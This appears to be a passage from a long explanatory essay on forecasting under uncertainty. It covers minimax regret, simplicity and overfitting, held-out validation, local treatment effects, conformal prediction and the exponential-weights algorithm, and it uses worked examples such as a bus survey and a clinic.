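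Some ranges are safe from this problem. The worst-case range of 30 to 80 percent allows for every reason a household might have had for not answering the survey, including reasons nobody has imagined. A state space made of models is much more vulnerable. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used minimax regret to choose a climate policy, treating each of several climate models as possibly correct. Manski notes that studies comparing such models usually include whichever ones research teams choose to submit. If all of those models leave out the same physical process, the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them could still do badly.

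The bus survey's range reliably describes only what households would have said when the city asked. If a large employer on the route closes before the line opens, fewer than 30 percent may use it. Adding a state called "something else" would not help, because the council cannot calculate regret without knowing how each action would turn out in that state. The council could instead allow every share from 0 to 100 percent, but building and not building would then each have a maximum regret of $5 million, and minimax regret would no longer favor either.

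## Why not settle on the simplest or best-performing model?

Many researchers avoid ranges by settling on a single model. Some choose the simplest model that fits the data, and others choose the one that best predicts data it has not seen. Others change the question to one they can answer exactly with their data.

### Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary. He thought "simplicity" and "fruitfulness" should guide the choice, although he admitted that nobody can define either completely objectively. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what each one predicts. Friedman would find this hard to answer because he considered prediction the ultimate goal of science, and an arbitrary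 choice of hypothesis can make the forecast arbitrary too. The straight line and the exponential, for example, fit the six points from the first example almost equally well but forecast 35 and 43 for period 16.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne claimed in 1997 that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other, and that this is a basic principle of reasoning which does not rest on evidence. Manski replies that he knows of no serious foundation for this belief, and that "simplicity" is too vague to guide a choice.

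Simplicity is too vague to settle the choice between some models. The constant is simplest if we count the numbers a forecaster has to estimate, since it has only one, but the line and the exponential have two each. Which of those two looks simpler depends on the scale, because on a logarithmic scale the exponential is straight and the line is curved. In the bus survey, assuming that households that didn't respond are just like those that did gives a forecast of 60 percent, while the equally simple assumption that none of them will ride the bus gives 30 percent.

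Even if Swinburne's claim were true, it would not justify relying on a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent probability to a series having no trend, and a smaller probability to every other exact slope. "No trend" is then the most probable hypothesis, but it is still 90 percent likely to be false.

Manski and Dominitz also argue that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, since particles combine into planets and individuals into nations. This objection is weaker, because Swinburne could reply that simple laws govern complicated things. But Manski adds that understanding the parts is not enough to understand what they form. A forecaster predicting inflation needs to know how millions of pricing decisions combine, and even if each firm followed simple rules, prices might not follow a simple path.

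### Simplicity as protection against overfitting

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023; journal version 2025) that a forecaster who wants a guarantee about errors has to choose from a simple set of hypotheses. He defends simplicity without claiming that the truth is simple.

Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 past cases and a list of rules for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and chooses the rule that made the fewest mistakes on those cases. If the list is long, some rule may have done well by luck, which statisticians call overfitting. A standard result limits this effect when the past and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If the list has ten rules, then with 95 percent probability every rule's error rate on the 1,000 cases is within 5.5 percentage points of its true error rate. If it has a million, the margin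 is 9.4 points. The chosen rule's true error rate is therefore at most 11 points higher than that of the best of the ten rules, or 19 points higher than that of the best of the million.

The shorter list gives a stronger guarantee, but it may not contain a good rule. If the best of the ten rules is wrong 30 percent of the time and the best of the million is wrong 10 percent of the time, the forecaster can be confident of an error rate below 41 percent with the short list and below 29 percent with the long one. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that what researchers already know about a problem should limit how far they simplify.

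When the number of possible rules is infinite, learning theorists measure simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For example, the set of all rules that send patients to a specialist if a test result is above some cutoff has a dimension of one, because no cutoff would send only the patient with the lower of two results. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution exists only if the dimension is finite. Sine curves with one adjustable number have an infinite dimension, so counting adjustable numbers can be a misleading measure of simplicity.

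The VC dimension describes a set of rules, not any single rule. A list of ten intricate rules gets the same guarantee as a list of ten short ones, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl recognized in 1978. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to regularization, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler model.

Manski's objections to Friedman and Swinburne do not apply to this argument, which uses a precise notion of simplicity and, as he acknowledges, does not assume that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be a useful concept for comparing how much computation algorithms need, but Sterkenburg leaves computation aside and argues from the size of prediction errors.

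As Sterkenburg recognizes, the argument is also limited because its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and compares the chosen rule only with others in the set. It gives a forecaster a reason to restrict the rules under consideration, but no reason to think that households that did not respond resemble those that did, or that a trend will continue for ten more periods.

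### Testing models on held-out data

Researchers usually choose the best-performing model by K-fold validation. They split the data into K equal parts, fit each model on all but one part, and measure its errors on the part left out. They repeat this until every part has been left out once, then choose the model with the smallest average error.

The six-point series is small enough to leave out one point at a time. The table shows the typical miss, which is the square root of the average squared error. In the last column, the forecaster instead fits each curve to the first five points and predicts the sixth.

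| Curve | Typical miss, leaving out each point in turn | Miss when predicting period 6 from periods 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Straight line | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Exponential | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The constant model does best on the first test but not on the second. A longer series would make both tests more reliable, but neither checks forecasts ten periods ahead, where the curves disagree most.

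Public prediction contests work on a similar principle. The organizers publish a training dataset, competitors submit prediction rules, and a referee scores the rules on data that nobody else has seen. Netflix ran the best-known contest, which asked competitors to predict its users' movie choices. Hiding the test data prevents competitors from fitting their rules to it, but the scores measure accuracy only on the kind of cases the organizers chose.

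Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) made the best-known case for judging models this way. As a consultant in the 1970s, he had tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. He fitted his models to five years of data and tested them on the next two, where they gave too many false alarms. He thought statisticians too often skipped such tests and relied on checks of how well a model fit the data used to build it. In a simulation with seven variables, the standard checks did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

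Breiman also found that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He compared single decision trees, which predict by applying a series of simple tests, with "random forests", which use the most common prediction from many trees. The forests made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent for recognizing letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent for diabetes. A forest is much harder to understand than a tree, so researchers will often have to choose between the simplest model and the most accurate one.

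Held-out accuracy may not single out one model either. A researcher who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many of them usually have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 different solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Models that are equally accurate on the test data may disagree about cases unlike those in the data.

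David Cox suggested that a black-box method might suit forecasts where the new cases are much like the old, such as short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. He also gave examples of prediction under different conditions, such as how the British epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, would develop, and how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10 percent would affect cancer rates in the United States. Researchers could not test those predictions directly on a held-out sample of past patients.

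Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and replied, "I agree." He thought that when a decision is necessary and data are scarce, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He and Cox therefore disagreed more about how much of statistics requires extrapolation than about whether held-out tests can justify it. About twenty years later, *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* supported him on the value of flexible predictive methods for complex problems. *The Two Cultures*, another retrospective, criticized him for putting prediction ahead of explanation and so mistaking one part of science for the whole.

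Climate forecasters face an extreme version of Cox's problem, because there is only one climate history and future conditions will be unlike it. Dozens of groups run climate models, and Manski notes that researchers have not been able to identify a best one from the historical record. Averaging the models does not solve this. The squared error of an average forecast never exceeds the average squared error of the individual forecasts, so having a lower error than that average is not evidence of skill. If the truth is 3 and two models predict 3.5 and 6, their squared errors average 4.6. The average forecast of 4.75 has a lower squared error, 3.1, but the first model's squared error is only 0.25.

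### Judging a method across possible populations

K-fold validation uses one sample from one population. Dominitz and Manski want researchers to calculate how a prediction method would perform on average across all the samples it might receive, and to repeat this for each possible pair of a population that could have produced the data and a population they might want to predict. Each pair is one state of nature. Dominitz and Manski call this comprehensive evaluation and favor choosing the method with the smallest maximum regret across these states.

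They illustrate it with patients who have liver cirrhosis. In mild cases the liver still works adequately, but patients with severe cirrhosis are likely to die within a year or two. An internist who can't tell whether a woman's case is mild or severe must either monitor her or refer her for aggressive treatment. On their scale, monitoring a mild case is worth 1, monitoring a severe case is worth 0, and aggressive treatment is worth 0.6 in either case. Aggressive treatment is better if the probability of severe disease is above 40 percent.

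The internist believes this probability is between 20 and 60 percent for women like this patient, and that the probability for similar men is within 10 points of the women's. She estimates the women's probability from past patients' records and acts as if the estimate were exact. Men's records add information but may introduce bias, so she has to decide how much weight to give them. The table shows the maximum regret for three choices of weight, with regret averaged over possible samples.

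| Records available | Women's records only | All records count equally | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 5 women, 15 men | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 30 women, 10 men | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

A regret of 0.030 could arise if the true probability is 60 percent and 15 percent of samples lead the internist to monitor the patient, with a loss of 0.2 each time. With ten women's records and ten men's, the best weighting counts each woman's record about three times as much as each man's.

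Dominitz and Manski warn that K-fold validation will sometimes choose weights far from the best ones, which could nearly double the maximum regret. This matches the second row, where the maximum regret is 0.065 using only women's records and 0.034 with the best weighting. But they do not run K-fold validation in the illustration. Because it chooses different weights for different samples, its maximum regret could be higher or lower than that of any fixed weighting. Researchers could find out by evaluating K-fold validation itself as one of the methods.

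The illustration also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the records. It therefore accounts for small samples but not for a future that differs from the past, which Dominitz and Manski consider particularly important.

Even this small problem takes a lot of computation. For each weighting, Dominitz and Manski simulated 20,000 samples for each of 2,500 combinations of the women's and men's probabilities, or 50 million samples. The same grid for ten groups of patients would have about 100 quadrillion combinations. They acknowledge that there is no general way to find the best method and that researchers often have to settle for comparing a few simple ones. They call on machine-learning researchers to help extend the approach to problems with many variables.

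They also claim that calculating performance across all possible populations removes the need for test samples, but this is true only if the list of populations includes the real one. If 75 percent of women like this patient had severe disease, the calculation would not reveal the problem, but a held-out sample of women might. A forecaster has good reason to use both, because held-out data can expose a bad list and a list can include conditions that the data do not cover.

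### Answering an easier question

Researchers who study policy effects often get exact answers by limiting the answer to a particular group of people. The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished a study's internal validity, whether its findings are credible for the people studied, from its external validity, whether they also apply to the people of interest. He considered internal validity more important. Economists who share this view look for situations that resemble a randomized experiment, an approach called design-based inference.

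One of its main tools is the local average treatment effect, which Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced in 1994. Suppose a city offers job training by lottery. Of the winners, 70 percent take the training, and 20 percent of the losers find the same training elsewhere. Later, 55 percent of the winners and 45 percent of the losers have jobs.

Winning therefore raised employment by 10 points and training by 50 points. If the lottery affects employment only through training, and nobody would train only if they lost, the whole difference in employment must come from the half of the population who train only if they win. Economists call these people compliers, and the average effect of training on them is then 10/0.5, or 20 points.

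The lottery provides much less information about everyone else. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who would train regardless of the lottery have jobs, and 40 percent of the people who would never train have jobs. Nobody can observe how the first group would do without training or how the second would do with it, so the average effect in either group could be anywhere from −40 to 60 points. These groups make up the other half of the population, so the average effect for everyone is between −10 and 40 points.

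Manski argues that economists who report only the 20 points sacrifice relevance for certainty. They want the effect on the whole population but can't estimate it credibly, so they report an effect that they can estimate. He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who in 1962 preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended design-based research in 2010, crediting it with a "credibility revolution" in economics. They argued that all evidence about causes comes from a particular time, place and design, and that using a model that looks more general doesn't make the data more representative. In their view, researchers learn how widely a result applies by accumulating studies in different settings. Imbens, replying to similar criticism the same year, presented the local effect as a second choice when data cannot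 establish the overall effect, and was open to reporting it alongside bounds for the whole population.

Which side is right depends on the decision. If the city is considering offering training to the losers too, it needs the effect of the offer, which is 10 points. The local effect also helps it compare the benefit of each additional trainee with the cost. Manski's claim that local effects are not relevant to policy is therefore too strong here, although he could reply that the 10 points come directly from comparing winners and losers. But if the city wants to require training for everyone, it needs the effect on the whole population, and 20 points could be a badly wrong estimate of that.

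The city can also combine the two approaches. If it assumes that the average effect on everyone else is within 10 points of the effect on compliers, it can conclude that training raises employment by 15 to 25 points overall.

### Can machine learning solve missing-data problems?

None of the three shortcuts recovers the missing outcomes. In a paper on artificial superintelligence written in 2025 and revised in 2026, Dominitz and Manski doubt that even a highly capable machine could work them out. Their argument combines a logical claim with an empirical one.

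More data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. This is a matter of logic and applies to people and machines alike, so no algorithm could learn from the bus survey alone how the households that did not respond would have answered.

Held-out tests can miss differences between households that answered a survey and those that didn't. Suppose developers test an algorithm for filling in missing answers by hiding some recorded answers and having it predict them. It may be 95 percent accurate, but every hidden answer came from a household that responded. Some machine-learning methods for filling in missing data train two algorithms against each other, one to generate values and the other to distinguish them from recorded ones. If this works perfectly, the generated values look just like recorded values, so they are accurate only if the missing values resemble recorded values too.

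Dominitz and Manski make the empirical claim that current AI systems based on machine learning will not be better than people at choosing credible assumptions about missing data. Their evidence comes mainly from published research, where they found that machine-learning researchers usually delete incomplete cases, reweight the data or fill the gaps with artificial values, generally assuming that data are missing at random. They found no use of weaker assumptions that lead to ranges of estimates, though they acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods.

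This evidence describes how machine-learning researchers have handled gaps in their data, much as most statisticians and social scientists have. It doesn't establish what an AI system could do if asked to propose and defend assumptions. Like a human researcher, such a system could use other information, such as follow-up studies of nonrespondents, administrative records and research on why people ignore surveys. The logical claim does not rule this out, because these are different kinds of data. Dominitz and Manski do not test the empirical claim, and they allow that AI may someday find an approach to uncertainty that people cannot yet imagine.

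Researchers could test econometricians and AI systems on surveys whose missing answers later became available, for example from tax records. Before seeing those records, each would state the largest gap they expect between respondents and non-respondents. The score would have to reflect both how often the true gap stayed within the stated limit and how narrow the limit was, since anyone can be right every time by allowing a gap of 100 points.

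## What does conformal prediction guarantee when the process is unknown?

Conformal prediction, the best-known distribution-free method, uses the errors a model made on held-out cases to put a range around the model's next forecast. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders developed the idea in the late 1990s, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the theory.

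### From past errors to a range

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. Suppose a clinic has records of 38 patients and wants to predict how many days the next patient will need to recover from an operation.

1. The clinic fits a model to half of the records. Any model will do, from a straight line to a neural network.
2. It uses the model to predict the recovery times of the other 19 patients, and notes the size of each error.
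3. It sorts these errors and takes the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of errors and α is the share of outcomes that the range may miss. For a 90 percent range, this is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it takes the 18th smallest error.
4. It adds this error to the new patient's prediction, and subtracts it, to get the two ends of the range.

If the 18th smallest error is 9 days and the model predicts 40 days, the range is 31 to 49 days. The largest error could be 12 days or 300 without changing the range.

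The proof that this range has a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome needs only exchangeability. If the 19 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, their 20 errors were equally likely to arrive in any order. When all 20 are sorted from smallest to largest, the new patient's error is therefore equally likely to be in each of the 20 places. The range contains the new patient's recovery time exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the others, which puts it in one of the first 18 places. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90 percent, and ties can only raise it.

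The same argument works for any number of errors, and rounding up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1) to the target. The clinic has to calibrate on records that weren't used to fit the model, because overfitting can make the errors on the fitted records too small.

With eight calibration errors, the clinic can guarantee 90 percent coverage only with an infinite range. A finite range would require the ninth-smallest error, since 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, and the clinic has only eight. If it used the largest of the eight, the new error would exceed it one time in nine, so coverage would be about 89 percent. A finite range needs at least nine errors for 90 percent coverage, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent.

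*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for people who have few real cases but many artificial ones, for example from an AI model. It guarantees slightly lower coverage, such as 85 percent instead of 90. Eight real errors are enough for that, because 0.85 × 9 rounds up to 8. The method combines the range from the real errors with one based on real and artificial cases together. Coverage can be close to 90 percent if the artificial cases resemble real ones, and it is at least 85 percent even if they are worthless.

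### What the clinic does and does not assume

The clinic assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of recovery times, and its model may be terrible. A model that always predicted zero days would have errors as large as the recovery times, so its ranges would be very wide, but they would still have 90 percent coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the ranges depends on the score, which measures how badly a prediction fits. The simplest score, the size of the error, gives every patient a range of the same width. Dividing each error by an estimate of how hard that patient's recovery time is to predict gives narrower ranges to patients whose recovery times are easier to predict.

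Exchangeability is also weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the clinic calls patients from a fixed waiting list in random order, the draws are not independent, because each call changes who is left. But every order is equally likely, so the guarantee holds.

However, exchangeability is a strong assumption about the future, because it covers the new patient as well as the old ones. It fails if patients get older from year to year or the clinic hires a new surgeon. The forecasts themselves can also make it fail, for example if doctors send patients home early when the model predicts a fast recovery, and this changes recovery times. When exchangeability fails, the "90 percent" range may never contain the outcome. This would happen if the model's error grew by a day with each patient, because the new error would always be the largest.

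Past errors can reveal a trend or a break, but no past data can show that the next error will resemble earlier ones. So it is misleading to say that conformal prediction assumes nothing about the process.

Suppose a forecaster fits a constant to the first three values of the series from the first example (15, 24, 16, 21, 18, 26) and calibrates it on the last three. With three errors, the highest possible guarantee is 75 percent, and the range is 10.7 to 26.0. This range is the same for periods 7 and 16, because exchangeability makes all future periods alike. If the forecaster instead fits a straight line to the first three values, the range for period 16 is 19.7 to 31.0.

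These two ranges rely on different assumptions. The assumption behind the straight line's range is hard to believe even if the true level does follow a line, because an error in the estimated slope matters little a few periods ahead but grows over 13 periods. The error in period 16 will therefore probably be larger than those in periods 4 to 6.

### Average coverage

The 90 percent is an average over both the forecaster's existing data and the new cases (Bian and Barber 2023, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*). A clinic whose 19 calibration patients were unusually easy to predict may have ranges that are too narrow for later patients. If the cases are independent draws, a clinic with 19 patients has about an 8 percent chance of getting ranges that cover fewer than 80 percent of future patients. With 500 calibration errors, coverage will usually be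 between 87 and 93 percent. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques 2023) shows that this spread does not depend on the distribution of the data.

More calibration data solve that problem, but some patients may still get worse ranges than others. If a tenth of patients are under 25, the clinic's ranges could be wrong for every one of them, right for everyone else, and still have 90 percent coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use a similar example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* to argue that average coverage is not enough in practice, because accurate predictions for other patients don't make up for a patient's own bad one.

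Patients would prefer conditional coverage, meaning a 90 percent chance of a correct range for people with exactly their characteristics. If the characteristics define a few large groups, the clinic can provide this by calibrating each group separately. To calibrate for patients under 25, it needs at least nine errors from that group. If a tenth of the clinic's patients are under 25, getting nine errors takes about 90 calibration patients, and the 19 in the example would include only about two from the group.

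### The trade-off as a theorem

Separate calibration fails when a characteristic varies continuously, as age, weight and blood pressure do, because no two patients are exactly alike. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can solve this problem without further assumptions. Any method that guarantees 90 percent coverage at every value of such a characteristic, for every possible distribution, produces ranges with infinite average length at almost every value.

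The data can never rule out a narrow exception. Suppose that patients between 41.300 and 41.301 years old take years to recover. The clinic has probably never treated anyone in that interval, so its records would look the same without the exception. A method that guarantees coverage at every age therefore has to give these patients a range long enough to include the extreme recovery times, whether or not the exception exists. Since the exception could be at any age and recovery could take any length of time, the range has to be infinitely long for patients of every age.

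This is another form of the missing-data problem in the bus survey. The clinic has observed nobody at any exact age, so the worst-case range for an unbounded outcome is infinite.

Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker but still useful guarantee, one that requires 90 percent coverage only in groups that make up at least some minimum share of patients. If that minimum is a tenth, a crude solution is to use ranges with 99 percent average coverage. These miss at most 1 percent of all patients, so even if every miss falls in one group that makes up a tenth of patients, they miss at most 10 percent of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every conceivable group of that size.

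| Groups that must have 90% coverage | Average coverage needed | Fewest calibration errors | Width on each side, if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 90% | 9 | 1.64 standard deviations |
| Any half of patients | 95% | 19 | 1.96 |
| Any tenth | 99% | 99 | 2.58 |
| Any hundredth | 99.9% | 999 | 3.29 |
| Patients at each exact value | 100% | No number is enough | Infinite |

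Protecting every group that makes up a tenth of patients makes the range 57 percent wider than the ordinary one if errors are normal, which seems tolerable. The increase is much larger if large errors are common. For errors that follow a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has far heavier tails, the range is 3.4 times as wide as the ordinary one.

The clinic can do better if it limits which groups it protects. Barber and colleagues give a method that covers every group in a chosen collection, such as all sets of similar patients. They prove that its ranges are close to the best of their kind if the collection is simple enough, as measured by the VC dimension, which Sterkenburg also uses for prediction rules. With more data, the clinic can use a more complex collection.

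The clinic can also assume more about the process. If recovery times change smoothly with age, each patient's recovery time helps predict those of patients of nearly the same age, and coverage at each exact age can approach 90 percent as records accumulate. This works because the clinic keeps getting patients on both sides of any given age, whereas smoothness alone did not help with forecasting beyond the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists other compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

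The impossibility result is a formal version of Manski's trade-off. Assuming smoothness makes the ranges finite, but the guarantee is then only as credible as that assumption.

### Predicting outcomes that are missing

Nonresponse is also a problem for conformal prediction. Using respondents as calibration cases for non-respondents assumes that the two groups are exchangeable, which is a simple form of the missing-at-random assumption. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables*, study what is possible without that assumption.

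Some coverage can be guaranteed without a new assumption. Suppose 96 percent of households report their income, and a range contains 94 percent of the reported incomes. The range then contains at least 90 percent (0.96 × 0.94) of all incomes, whatever the other households earn. Unlike a bound on the average income, this range can be finite, because it can leave out some incomes, including the extreme ones. But if only 78 percent of households respond, a finite range that contains every reported income is guaranteed to cover only 78 percent of all incomes.

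An instrumental variable, which affects whether researchers see an outcome but is unrelated to the outcome itself, can help here. Lee and colleagues give the example of a health survey in Zambia in which some interviewers were better than others at persuading people to take an HIV test. Which interviewer someone gets is unlikely to be related to whether they have HIV.

Suppose that half of households have low incomes and half have high incomes, and that a survey assigns two interviewers to households at random. Interviewer A gets answers from 96 percent of low-income households and 60 percent of high-income ones. For interviewer B, the rates are reversed. Each has an overall response rate of 78 percent, which is too low for a 90 percent range. But A's low-income respondents are 48 percent of everyone A approached, and B's high-income respondents are 48 percent of everyone B approached. Because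 of the random assignment, both interviewers approached the same kind of population, so their combined records reveal 96 percent of the income distribution.

Lee and colleagues call this share the identification index. They prove that every valid method produces ranges of infinite average width when the index is below the target coverage, even with unlimited data, but finite ranges are possible when it is above the target. Their practical method estimates several quantities, so its guarantee is approximate, with a shortfall in coverage that shrinks as the estimates improve.

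They applied it to the wages of 18,156 single men in Britain, 73 percent of whom had a recorded wage, using the benefits each man could claim if out of work as the instrument. By their estimate, the fitted method recovered 91 percent of the wage distribution, barely enough for a 90 percent range. The ranges were finite but wide, with the top about eight times the bottom.

Nobody knows what the men without recorded wages would have earned, so Lee and colleagues tested their method by hiding known wages. Its ranges covered 90.3 percent of the outcomes, while two versions of a method that assumes missing at random covered 86.8 and 84.9 percent. In a similar test with people's reported heights, their method also fell short, covering 87.0 percent.

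The guarantee for wages also depends on the assumption that, among men of the same age, schooling, region and family size, the benefits a man could claim (the instrument) are unrelated to the wage he could earn. That assumption may well be less credible than the random assignment in the invented example.

### Series in which the past affects the present

Most forecasts concern a series over time, such as prices or river levels, where one value depends on those before it. This violates exchangeability, yet split conformal prediction often works well on such data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They consider a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behavior does not change over time, and a model trained on separate data that does not use recent values of the series. Coverage then falls short of the target by at most

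τ/(*n* + 1) + 2β(τ)

Here *n* is the number of calibration errors, τ is any number of periods, and β(τ) measures how much dependence remains between parts of the series τ periods apart. The forecaster can use whichever τ gives the smallest total.

If dependence disappears after five periods, β(5) is zero and the shortfall is at most 5/(*n* + 1). With 500 calibration errors, a 90 percent range has at least 89 percent coverage. With 20 errors, the guarantee falls to 66 percent. Barber and Pananjady also prove that, for some series, the shortfall is at least about a fifth of this bound, so no general bound could be much smaller. They have similar results for models that use recent values and for models trained on the earlier part of the same series.

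Dependence also makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. Suppose that 84 of the next 100 outcomes fall inside their 90 percent ranges. If misses are independent, the typical deviation from 90 is 3, so 84 would be fairly surprising. If hits and misses come in runs of four, the typical deviation is 6, and 84 is unremarkable. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives the distribution of realized coverage for dependent data. When dependence is very strong and long-lasting, this distribution may not be close to normal even in large samples, so the usual rules of thumb can fail.

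Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, instead adapt the method to series that they assume follow a Markov process, in which the next value depends only on a fixed number of recent ones. Suppose a river's level tomorrow depends only on its level today. The raw levels are not exchangeable, since high days tend to follow high days. But a forecaster can estimate the distribution of tomorrow's level for each level today, and record the percentile at which each actual level fell in its predicted distribution. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, these percentiles would be independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. The forecaster can therefore apply conformal prediction to the percentiles and translate the result back into river levels.

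Dai and colleagues bound the gap between this method's average coverage and the target for any sample size, and they prove that the gap shrinks to zero as the series gets longer. They also prove that coverage given the most recent values, such as today's river level, approaches the target in long series.

The second result is a form of conditional coverage, which nobody can guarantee without assumptions. Dai and colleagues assume that the process is stationary, that its dependence on the past fades quickly, that its distributions are smooth, and that its values stay within some limits. Their bound also includes constants whose values they do not give, so a forecaster with 60 observations cannot turn it into a guaranteed percentage. These assumptions may be reasonable for a river with a stable climate and no new dams, but stationarity is much harder to believe for inflation.

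*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews other changes to the method. Some give more weight to certain calibration errors, and others keep updating the list of errors. Adaptive methods adjust the target coverage as new outcomes fall inside or outside the prediction intervals. These methods don't need to assume stationarity, but they offer a different kind of guarantee.

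### Distribution-free forecasts without a guarantee

Forecasters also use "distribution-free" in a weaker sense, for methods that do not assume a particular type of distribution, such as the normal. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to forecast the whole distribution of an outcome several periods ahead. The training penalizes both inaccurate forecasts and large changes between successive forecasts for the same date. Such changes matter to a shop that orders stock three weeks ahead, for example, because it may have to pay to change its order each time the forecast moves.

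The problem appears in a simulation where a seller can revise an order twice. Two forecasters are equally accurate at every stage, but one keeps switching between forecasting too high and too low. When the seller acts on each new forecast, the seller earns 0.8 percent more profit with the steadier forecaster if margins are high and 2.1 percent more if they are low. On two real datasets, Van Belle and colleagues found that their training method made forecasts more stable without much loss of accuracy.

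This evidence comes from experiments, without a theorem about coverage. The network could be badly overconfident about a new series, and nothing in the method limits how often outcomes fall outside its ranges. A forecaster could calibrate those ranges with split conformal prediction, which works with any model. That would guarantee coverage on average if the errors were exchangeable, but recalibrating after each new observation could bring back some of the instability that the training removed.

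## What can be guaranteed when the future need not resemble the past?

Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases stop resembling past ones. Other guarantees hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks after studying the forecaster's method. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) sets out much of the theory. It allows any mechanism to generate the outcomes, random or not, including one that reacts to earlier forecasts.

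When the future need not resemble the past, a forecaster can still guarantee a loss close to that of the best of several rival methods, ranges with the right average coverage, or probabilities that match observed frequencies. These guarantees are weaker than a guarantee of accurate forecasts, which nobody can give under these conditions.

### Following expert advice

Suppose a forecaster hears from 10 experts each day before she forecasts the chance of rain. An expert can be a person, a model or a fixed rule such as "always 30 percent". If she only had to forecast yes or no, and knew that one expert would never make a mistake, she could follow the majority of the experts who had been right every time so far. Each of her mistakes would rule out at least half of those experts, so she would make at most three.

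Real experts all make mistakes, so the exponential-weights algorithm reduces their influence without removing them.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by *e*^(−η × loss), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and η sets how quickly the weights react.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with *N* experts, *T* rounds and η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), the forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most

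√((*T* ln *N*)/2)

Regret here is the forecaster's excess loss over the best expert, whereas in the bus line example it was measured against the best action in each state. For 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the excess is at most 34, or 0.034 a round. The result requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. Squared error on a probability forecast is convex.

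The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, which starts at *N*. After *T* rounds it is at least the best expert's own weight, *e*^(−η*L**), where *L** is that expert's total loss. But the forecaster's forecast is an average of the experts' forecasts, so whenever she loses a lot, the experts she relied on must have lost a lot too, and the total weight falls. If *L* is her total loss, the final weight is at most *N* × *e*^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8). Combining the two limits gives

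*L* − *L** ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The argument never uses any fact about where the outcomes came from.

A forecaster who does not know *T* in advance can lower η as the rounds pass. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that her excess loss is then at most √(*T* ln *N*), or 48 in the example. The limit rises surprisingly slowly as experts are added. With a million experts and a known *T*, it is 83, so a forecaster who cannot decide between many models doesn't have to pick one.

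The guarantee is relative to the best expert. If that expert's squared error averages 0.30 a round, the forecaster's could be as high as 0.334, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 percent. She can protect herself by adding "always 50 percent" to the list of experts.

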